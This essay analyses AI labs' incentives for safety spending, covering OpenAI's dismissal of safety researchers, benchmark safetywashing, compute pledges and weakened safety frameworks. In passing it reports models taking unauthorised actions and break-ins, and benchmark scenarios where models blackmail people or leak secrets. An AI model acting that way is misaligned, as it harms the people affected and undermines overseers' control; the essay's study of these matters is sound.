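At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in independently. The dispute that followed centres on a conversation with an outside evaluator.

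OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, saying only that its work requires "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

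Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and say they kept to the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

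Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which she had once needed for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove her access after she asked it to, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along. If so, someone could act in good faith and still break a rule as the company later understood it. OpenAI insists its policies were clear. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the rules as they stood in August and the messages that supposedly broke them. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what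 kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is true, because they can't tell exactly what would get them dismissed. If fear cut each knowledgeable employee's yearly chance of speaking out from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 100 speaks out in a year would fall from 63% to 18%. In the earlier example, the premium needed to keep the lab honest would rise from about 1 to 3.7. A lab with a good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling information can limit this damage by telling its staff what the rule was. The three researchers ask for clear rules about working with outsiders, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations.

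### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, argues in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) that people who put safety first should no longer work at the leading labs. He admits that for years he dismissed colleagues' warnings because it was painful to think that his life's work might do harm, and he suspects that researchers at the labs are now reasoning the same way. He thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the labs' main aim of releasing the next model.

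Bengio also offers them another place to work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design, and the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to it. The advice is therefore practical, but Bengio is also an employer looking for staff.

One argument for staying at a lab, which Bengio concedes, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can study models that nobody outside has seen and object before a release. Many also believe that less conscientious people would replace them. Benton reports this of friends in the labs, who also worry that by staying they may take part in enormous harm. In their letter, published the same day as Bengio's essay, the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed call researchers inside the company "a frontline defense" and urge former colleagues to keep holding the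 company to its mission.

The case for staying at a lab depends on the researcher's job. Someone who makes models more capable speeds up the race by staying, and can't claim to be slowing it from inside unless they also have some say over releases. The case is much stronger for someone who tests models or investigates incidents. Suppose 100 employees know about a lab's shortcuts, and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year. If half of them leave, the yearly chance that at least one remaining employee speaks out falls from 63% to 39%. Those who leave can say what they know when they go, but they won't know what the lab does the following year.

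For that reason, researchers who say "I can do more good inside" ought to test the claim. They might ask what they have changed in the past year that a replacement would have let through, and what they would refuse to do. If they can't answer the second question, the lab has no reason to fear losing them, and they can keep finding reasons to stay, as Bengio did. Schneider and colleagues' experiments point to the opposite mistake, turning down a job where one could have reduced the harm.

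### Whether any of this changed spending

The largest collective statement from lab employees came before most of these departures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch in July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and more followed. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatures from OpenAI.

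The letter says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks governments to make it possible to slow down together. It makes no request about the labs' spending, and none of the signers promised to resign if their lab ignored it. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, so the letter was not really a revolt against management.

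OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan describes this as partly a response to growing concern among staff and others. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing would waste about $192 million by leaving it all idle for a week, more than the $120 million wage discount in the earlier example. But a lab can use the computers for other work during a pause, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

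Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #81*) describe a surge of public interest in AI risk, which lab chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. On 12 September, days after Coxon's post, Altman followed Anthropic's lead and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI much like an employee's. The timing suggests that the resignation helped bring about this promise, but OpenAI already had a strong reason to make it after the Hugging Face break-in, on which METR had published a report in late August.

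None of this shows that any lab raised its alignment budget because of a departure or the letter. Zeki's figures also do not show whether the autumn's resignations made recruitment harder, because Zeki compiled them in August.

One departure costs a lab very little. If replacing an employee costs the $2 million assumed earlier for recruitment and lost work, replacing Coxon would cost about as much as a lab with a computing budget of $10 billion a year spends on computing in two hours. Replacing all 394 OpenAI signers would cost $788 million. Employees have far more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. The employees wanted him back, but they also had valuable shares to protect. No comparable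 group has yet made the same threat over safety.

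## Why these motives favour visible safety work

A lab that wants to impress customers or job applicants has to do something they will notice. Papers, published policies and test scores are visible safety work, because outsiders can see that they exist and form some view of their quality. Internal checks are mostly hidden, so an engineer who finds and quietly repairs a broken safety test impresses nobody outside the lab, though the repair may lower the risk more than a paper on how to read a model's internal states.

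### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is a teacher who gets a bonus for pupils' test scores. The bonus encourages the teacher to work harder, but also to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or good writing. If tested and untested teaching compete for the same hours, the best contract may have a small bonus or none. Such a contract works because teachers do some of the untested teaching without extra pay.

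A simple version of their model fits an AI lab. Let v be the amount of visible safety work and h the amount of hidden safety work. Outsiders reward each unit of visible work with b, by buying more from the lab or accepting lower pay to work there. They give nothing for hidden work, but the lab itself values each unit at λ, because its managers care about the result or fear a disaster. The work costs

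(v² + h²)/2 + kvh.

The squared terms make each extra unit of either kind cost more than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, measures how much doing more of one kind raises the cost of the other. It is positive when both kinds need the same researchers and computers.

The lab does more of each kind until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives b = v + kh and λ = h + kv. Solving these two equations gives

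v = (b − kλ)/(1 − k²) and h = (λ − kb)/(1 − k²).

The table takes λ = 1.

| Outside reward b | Visible work, k = 0.5 | Hidden work, k = 0.5 | Visible work, k = −0.5 | Hidden work, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When k is 0.5, raising the outside reward from 1 to 1.5 doubles visible work and halves hidden work. Total work rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the lab could truthfully say it was doing more safety work than before. At a reward of 2, hidden work stops.

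Each extra unit of visible work displaces k units of hidden work, so a bigger outside reward lowers the risk only if a unit of visible work does more than k times as much good as a unit of hidden work. If k is 0.5, the reward lowers the risk when visible work is two-thirds as useful as hidden work, but raises it when visible work is only a third as useful.

When k is negative, a higher reward increases hidden work instead of reducing it. Researchers who prepare a method for publication may have to document it, fix its faults and build tools that their colleagues then use on the lab's own models. With k at −0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 increases hidden work from 2 to 2.33. Both kinds of work are higher throughout in this case, because each makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that the case for giving teachers a bonus is stronger if teaching basic skills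 makes it easier to teach harder ones.

Within the same lab, publishing probably helps internal work in some cases and competes with it in others. A team that builds tools for inspecting models may well do better internal work because it publishes. But in the week before a release, someone may have to choose between finishing a paper and rerunning a test.

Customers and applicants see little of a lab's hidden work, but its own researchers see some of it and may leave if there is too little. A lab that wants to keep safety-minded researchers therefore has more reason to do hidden work than one that only wants to attract them or improve its reputation with customers. Suppose the wish to keep these researchers makes each unit of hidden work worth another 0.5 to the lab. With b at 1.5 and k at 0.5, hidden work then rises from 0.33 to 1, and visible work falls from 1.33 to 1.

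An employer who sees a bonus distorting the work can cut the bonus, but nobody sets the reward that outsiders give an AI lab. The lab can still use two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies. It can give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that neither has to neglect one kind for the other. It can also use rules where rewards don't work, and could, for example, forbid any release until a particular person has signed off on the internal checks. Separate teams would still compete for the same budget, though, so the lab's managers would have to choose between the two kinds of work, as its researchers did before.

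Evidence from other industries supports the basic result. In an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, Hong, Hossain and colleagues found that a bonus for quantity led workers to sacrifice quality (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after American nursing homes had to disclose some measures of their quality, their scores improved on those measures and got worse on the ones they didn't report. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources that go into quality, so they seem to have shifted effort toward the reported measures rather than saved money.

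However, people also respond to published results because they want to do good work, not just to win customers. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania after the state began publishing their results. When surgeons learned something new about their own performance, the response due to their wish to do well was four times as large as the response due to profit. Safety researchers may be similar, in which case measuring their work could improve it even when no customer reads the results.

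### Which signals would cost a careless lab more

A signal is something outsiders can observe and use to infer a quality they can't observe. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained when this works. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore identify able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful.

Spending on safety shows outsiders that a lab is careful only if the same act would cost a careless lab more. Suppose a lab gains 100 if people think it is careful. If an act costs a careful lab 60 and a careless one 120, only the careful lab will do it. If the act costs both of them 90, both will do it, and outsiders won't learn which lab is careful, however much the two spend.

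Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this way of thinking to AI developers and asks how easily each signal can be faked. A statement of good intentions is not enough on its own, because anyone can make one. But a lab that sends expensive signals may not be able to keep up with its competitors.

A careless lab spends about as much to produce a research paper as a careful lab does. The careless lab may have to pay safety-minded researchers more, but it can still hire good people and give them a budget. The paper shows that somebody did the work, and other researchers can check it, but it doesn't show that the lab uses the method on the models it sells.

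Policy documents require even less of a lab. A lab gives up nothing by promising to "test thoroughly", because nobody could prove that it had broken the promise. Promising a named outside tester 30 days with every model before release is harder for a careless lab than for a careful one. A careful lab would have allowed time for testing anyway, while a careless lab in a hurry would have to give up a month of sales or publicly break its word. Even this promise means little if the lab can rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient.

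Delaying a release can be a good signal that a lab is careful. Suppose a month's delay costs any lab $300 million in sales, but a careful lab values the extra month of testing at $200 million. The delay then costs the careful lab a net $100 million and a careless lab the full $300 million. If a reputation for care is worth $200 million, only the careful lab will wait. But the signal works only if outsiders know that the model was ready. A lab that is still fixing bugs, or is short of computers to run the model on, can describe an unavoidable delay as caution. A lab far ahead of its rivals also loses less by waiting, so its delay is weaker evidence of care.

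Admitting failures should harm a careless lab more than a careful one, because the careless lab has more to admit. This holds only if the lab admits all its failures. It could admit one small failure and keep quiet about the rest, or it might never have looked for the rest.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A lab's score on a safety benchmark would be a useful signal if the lab could raise it only by taking care over safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that labs could often raise their scores simply by building more capable models.

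They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
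|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
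| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely related to capability. On those, a lab could train a bigger model, do no safety work, and report the higher score as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". One of their examples is Google DeepMind, which used part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. That part mostly tests whether a model can answer questions, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

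A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because users are better off with a truthful model whether it became truthful through safety work or through size alone. But they can learn little from the score about how careful the lab is. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

The models in that study are long out of date. Newer benchmarks often test models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks, and the pattern there is less consistent. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally plan long tasks more safely. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

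Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to complete more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%), but they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−44%). The second correlation weakened to −16% when the researchers compared 40 models, so the initial result may have depended on which models they included.

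They also found that some scores don't mean what a buyer would expect. In R-Judge, a model has to decide whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they scored. The AgentHarm benchmark gives models harmful tasks, and a model that attempts a task and fails gets as much credit as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, came top on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, getting only 4% right.

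A lab that chooses its benchmarks after seeing the results can often find one that makes its model look good. More benchmarks may only give it more to choose from. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings.

### Why a lab that looks for faults can appear less safe

Suppose a careful lab's models cause four serious incidents a year, and the lab finds and reports three of them. A careless lab's models cause 20, but the lab hardly looks for them, so it finds and reports one. Anyone who judges safety by the number of reports will think the careless lab is three times as safe, even though its models cause five times as many incidents.

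Outsiders could correct for this if they knew what share of its incidents each lab had missed. A lab that finds 75% of its incidents and reports three has had about four, while a lab that finds 5% and reports one has had about 20. So a lab's account of how it searched can matter as much as the number of incidents it found. When Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models, it also said how many transcripts it had searched. That helps, but outsiders still can't tell what share of all incidents such a search would catch.

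Outsiders could also treat a lab's silence about safety as bad news, which would push every lab with a decent record to disclose it. But a silent lab may have no findings to disclose because it never looked for problems, and it can honestly say that it has none.

Hospitals faced a similar problem when American states began to publish hospital death rates. New York released figures for heart bypass surgery from December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been. But surgeons could improve their figures by turning away patients they knew were sicker than the records showed. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier patients.

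Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. Among people who had bypass surgery, the one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies, which looked only at patients who had the operation, had taken similar results as evidence that the report cards improved care. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, because hospitals can't easily turn such patients away.

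Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, and so were probably sicker, did worse. The share who came back with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but not significantly in another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the death rate among surgical patients fell because surgeons operated on healthier people, not because care had improved.

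They warn against reading this too negatively, because they could observe only the first few years and the report cards did some good by steering sicker patients towards teaching hospitals. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues reviewed the research since 2000 and found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also continued signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases.

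Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, instead of only those a surgeon chose to operate on. An AI lab's equivalent would be to publish the results of every safety test it ran, including those that went badly. Labs can be more selective than hospitals could, because a hospital has to record a death, while a lab decides which tests to run.

Outsiders can learn something even from flawed disclosure. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* found that stroke patients received all the recommended care 95.2% of the time at American hospitals that publish their stroke results, and 92.3% of the time at those that don't. The difference is real but small, and publishing may not have caused it. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes improved for an official inspection and dropped nearly all the improvements as soon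 as it ended. Their ratings were a poor guide to ordinary care, but still helped predict which homes were better.

### Whether alignment research is marketing

Ren and colleagues name public relations as one of three causes of safetywashing. They say companies present capability gains as safety gains to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. The other two causes involve researchers more than companies. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants.

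A broader version of the charge is that even good alignment research, with no misleading scores, can help a lab fend off stricter rules and recruit people who then make its models more capable.

Labs have a motive to use safety work as marketing, but Ren and colleagues' correlations show only that labs could pass off capability gains as safety progress, not how often they do it on purpose. A lab's motive also doesn't determine whether its research is sound. Drug companies run trials because they want to sell drugs, and those trials can still show whether a drug works.

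Defenders of published research can point out that others can criticise and use it. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, found the weakness in R-Judge by running its published code. They took their blackmail and leaking scenarios from a 2025 paper co-written by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. In those scenarios Mistral Large, a French company's model, blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. The published scenarios let outsiders compare models from competing companies, whatever the motive for releasing them.

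Reuse also changes the calculation in the two-task model. A hidden check at one lab protects only that lab's models. If four other labs adopt a published method, it may do more good than hidden work of the same cost. Outsiders would then be right to reward the published work, even though the reward displaces some hidden work.

This defence is weakest for the most important claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that published safety claims are hardest to reproduce where errors would have the worst consequences. Anyone with a modest budget can rerun a public benchmark on a model already on sale, but outsiders can't rerun a test of whether an unreleased model would help someone build a weapon. The lab also has good reason not to publish all the details of such a test, so readers have to trust its account of the result.

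Critics can also examine only what a lab chooses to publish. Its papers might pass every check even if the lab skipped an internal test that would have caught a dangerous fault.

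## What AI labs have promised, spent and withdrawn

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise by any AI lab to spend on alignment. It announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Alignment researchers need a lot of compute, or computing power, to experiment on large models and can't afford to buy it themselves, so the promise was likely to appeal to them as well as to the public.

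### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to that share. It got far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the magazine's investigation.

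It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more.

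| Year | Lab's total computing | Share for safety if the lab gives 20 units a year | Share for safety if the lab gives 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

By the fourth year, this lab could be keeping its promise while spending less than 1% of its computing on alignment. The four years don't end until July 2027, so if most of the computing was planned for the fourth year, the 1–2% that the New Yorker reported would not yet have broken the promise.

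OpenAI has not used that defence. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the whole company, and said it was still honouring that commitment. A company-wide commitment is much easier to meet, since OpenAI decides which of its work counts as safety. This description is also hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which presented the computing and the new team as parts of one effort.

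Recruitment probably explains the pledge best. The announcement invited machine-learning experts to apply, and applicants couldn't find out how much computing power the team would get until they joined. The pledge then began to hurt OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and went to a competitor. This is roughly what Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts when an employer uses a mission to recruit people without binding itself to that mission.

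### Closing and merging safety teams

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team days after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved the roughly 25 remaining staff to other teams. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing, with "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They played down theoretical work on models that didn't exist yet.

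In February 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team of six or seven people, calling this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. In July its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research teams. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

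A lab can close a safety team without spending less on safety. If 25 people continue the same work in other departments, the lab pays them just as much, and they may have more influence over the models it sells. Altman and Brockman's reasoning has some merit, because a safety researcher who works with the people training a model can change it before it is finished.

But a separate team also has a leader who can argue for its budget. Kahn's sources said that when Superalignment lost Sutskever, it lost the only member with enough standing to get computing power from the rest of the company. A manager responsible for both research and safety has to decide alone how much each receives, under the same pressure to finish the next model. Safety work on AI much more capable than today's is the easiest kind to postpone, since no product depends on it this year.

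Neither reputation nor recruitment explains these closures, which brought OpenAI bad publicity and gave alignment researchers a reason to work elsewhere. Its managers must have expected the new structure to be worth the damage, or the damage to be small. Outsiders can't tell how spending changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many people or how much computing power it devotes to safety.

### The 6% estimate

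Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research.

The total covers computing for research and development, so it leaves out the computing used to answer customers' questions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, adds that safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative. It left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing for its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use.

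Anthropic also points out that safety research generally needs less computing than training a new model, so the share of computing spent on safety doesn't measure the share of effort. For example, one system that monitors Anthropic's own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer. These reviewers may do some of the most valuable safety work in the company, but the time they spend reading doesn't count toward the 6%.

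One week of data is weak evidence even about Anthropic, because safety's share of computing can change while the amount of safety research stays the same. If a lab uses six units of computing on safety research and 94 on all other research, and the other work then falls by half because a large training run has ended, safety's share rises from 6% to 11%.

The share also depends on what the lab counts as safety work. If ten of the 94 units improve both safety and capability, the lab could report 6% or 16%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition for agreements to limit how fast labs improve their models. They accept that nobody can draw the boundary exactly, but they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety, because labs will redescribe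 their work if a limit depends on it. Anthropic's choice to exclude mixed work is similarly cautious. A lab that counted mixed work as safety would look more generous without spending more.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published figures comparable to Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's 20% pledge isn't comparable because it used a different total and period, and because OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing. The 6% therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic spends more or less on safety than its rivals. Without an earlier figure from Anthropic, it doesn't show a trend either.

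Anthropic's most likely motive for publishing a number that looks small and invites criticism was to get rivals to accept a common rule, which would also spare it from slowing down alone. A company that wanted only to impress customers could have chosen the 12%, or counted the mixed work. Anthropic released the measurements days after Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down together, and it set out its methods so that other labs could use them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so might help to enforce an agreement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any agreement short of switching off the chips would need regular, verified reports of this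 kind.

### How safety frameworks spread

In a safety framework, a lab states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, more companies promised governments that they would write one. Twelve developers now have one.

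Anthropic calls it a race to the top when rivals copy a lab's safety practices. The reasoning, as *Two Anthropics* explains it, is that less careful labs will set the industry's standards if careful ones don't compete at the front. A careful lab at the front can publish its safety practices and hire the best alignment researchers, and its rivals then have to keep up. An analysis published by Fudan University instead treats Anthropic's safety stance as a narrative that strengthens its market position. The two accounts are partly compatible, because rivals have a commercial reason to copy a safety practice only if it helps the lab that started it.

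Imitation among rivals can explain why the first two followers published frameworks. It explains the other nine less well, because they published only after the companies and governments had met in Seoul. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a framework, so doing so no longer reveals much about their motives. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect imitation to be enough, since its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the goal of making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law".

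Once every leading lab has a framework, having one no longer sets a lab apart. Outsiders have to compare what the documents commit each lab to, which is hard and often unrewarding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

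### How the frameworks weakened

Labs have also rewritten their frameworks, usually in ways that bind them less. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared individual commitments before and after 12 revisions by seven developers. About three quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Zhu then checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For 64% of the changes, someone who read only that account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard that gave credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Developers' accounts failed the stricter standard more often for weakened commitments (70%) than for strengthened ones (52%).

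| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly identified in the lab's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, draft to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

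Some individual changes are more informative than the totals. OpenAI's draft committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 reduced this to a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and OpenAI did not include the reduction among the 12 changes it listed. Google DeepMind had tied one warning level to AI research speeding up substantially, with a doubling as its example. It removed the example while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels. Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not say so in its account of the changes.

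Anthropic has in other respects been the most open of these labs. It is the only one that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

These counts give a trivial promise the same weight as a vital one, and a lab might have good reason to drop a commitment that did no good. Zhu had Claude models do the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. This could bias the results because Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the labs studied, though the results are not flattering to Anthropic. Readers also disagreed quite often about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, so it is worth keeping the lenient figure beside the strict one.

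Zhu does not claim that the labs hid anything on purpose, and the people who write these accounts may just be more excited about what they have added. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if labs earn their reputation by having a framework and outsiders rarely reread it. A lab would then get credit for publishing a commitment and could drop it with little harm to its reputation if it later became burdensome. Competition can also weaken promises directly. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

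### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to stop building its models if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them, as Sarah Myers West summarised it in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. West co-directs the institute, a research group critical of the industry. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the promise to stop unilaterally.

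Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone would achieve little, an argument it repeated in June, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. It said one company could easily stop, but that would mainly give another company the lead, and the world might be less safe if that company were less careful. A useful pause would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

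This is a serious argument, but it was just as strong when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, because Anthropic already had competitors and nothing suggested that they would wait. Anthropic had presumably hoped that rivals and governments would make similar promises, and by 2026 they had done so only in part. Anthropic could still have kept its promise, but withdrew it as AI approached the levels at which a pause might have been needed.

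A lab gives up nothing by promising to pause while the danger is remote. People disagree about how close Anthropic now is to its own warning levels. Its current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR and relied on its public report on Anthropic, but did not take part in that investigation. If informed people can disagree about whether a lab has reached a threshold, the lab's own judgment will usually decide when its obligations begin.

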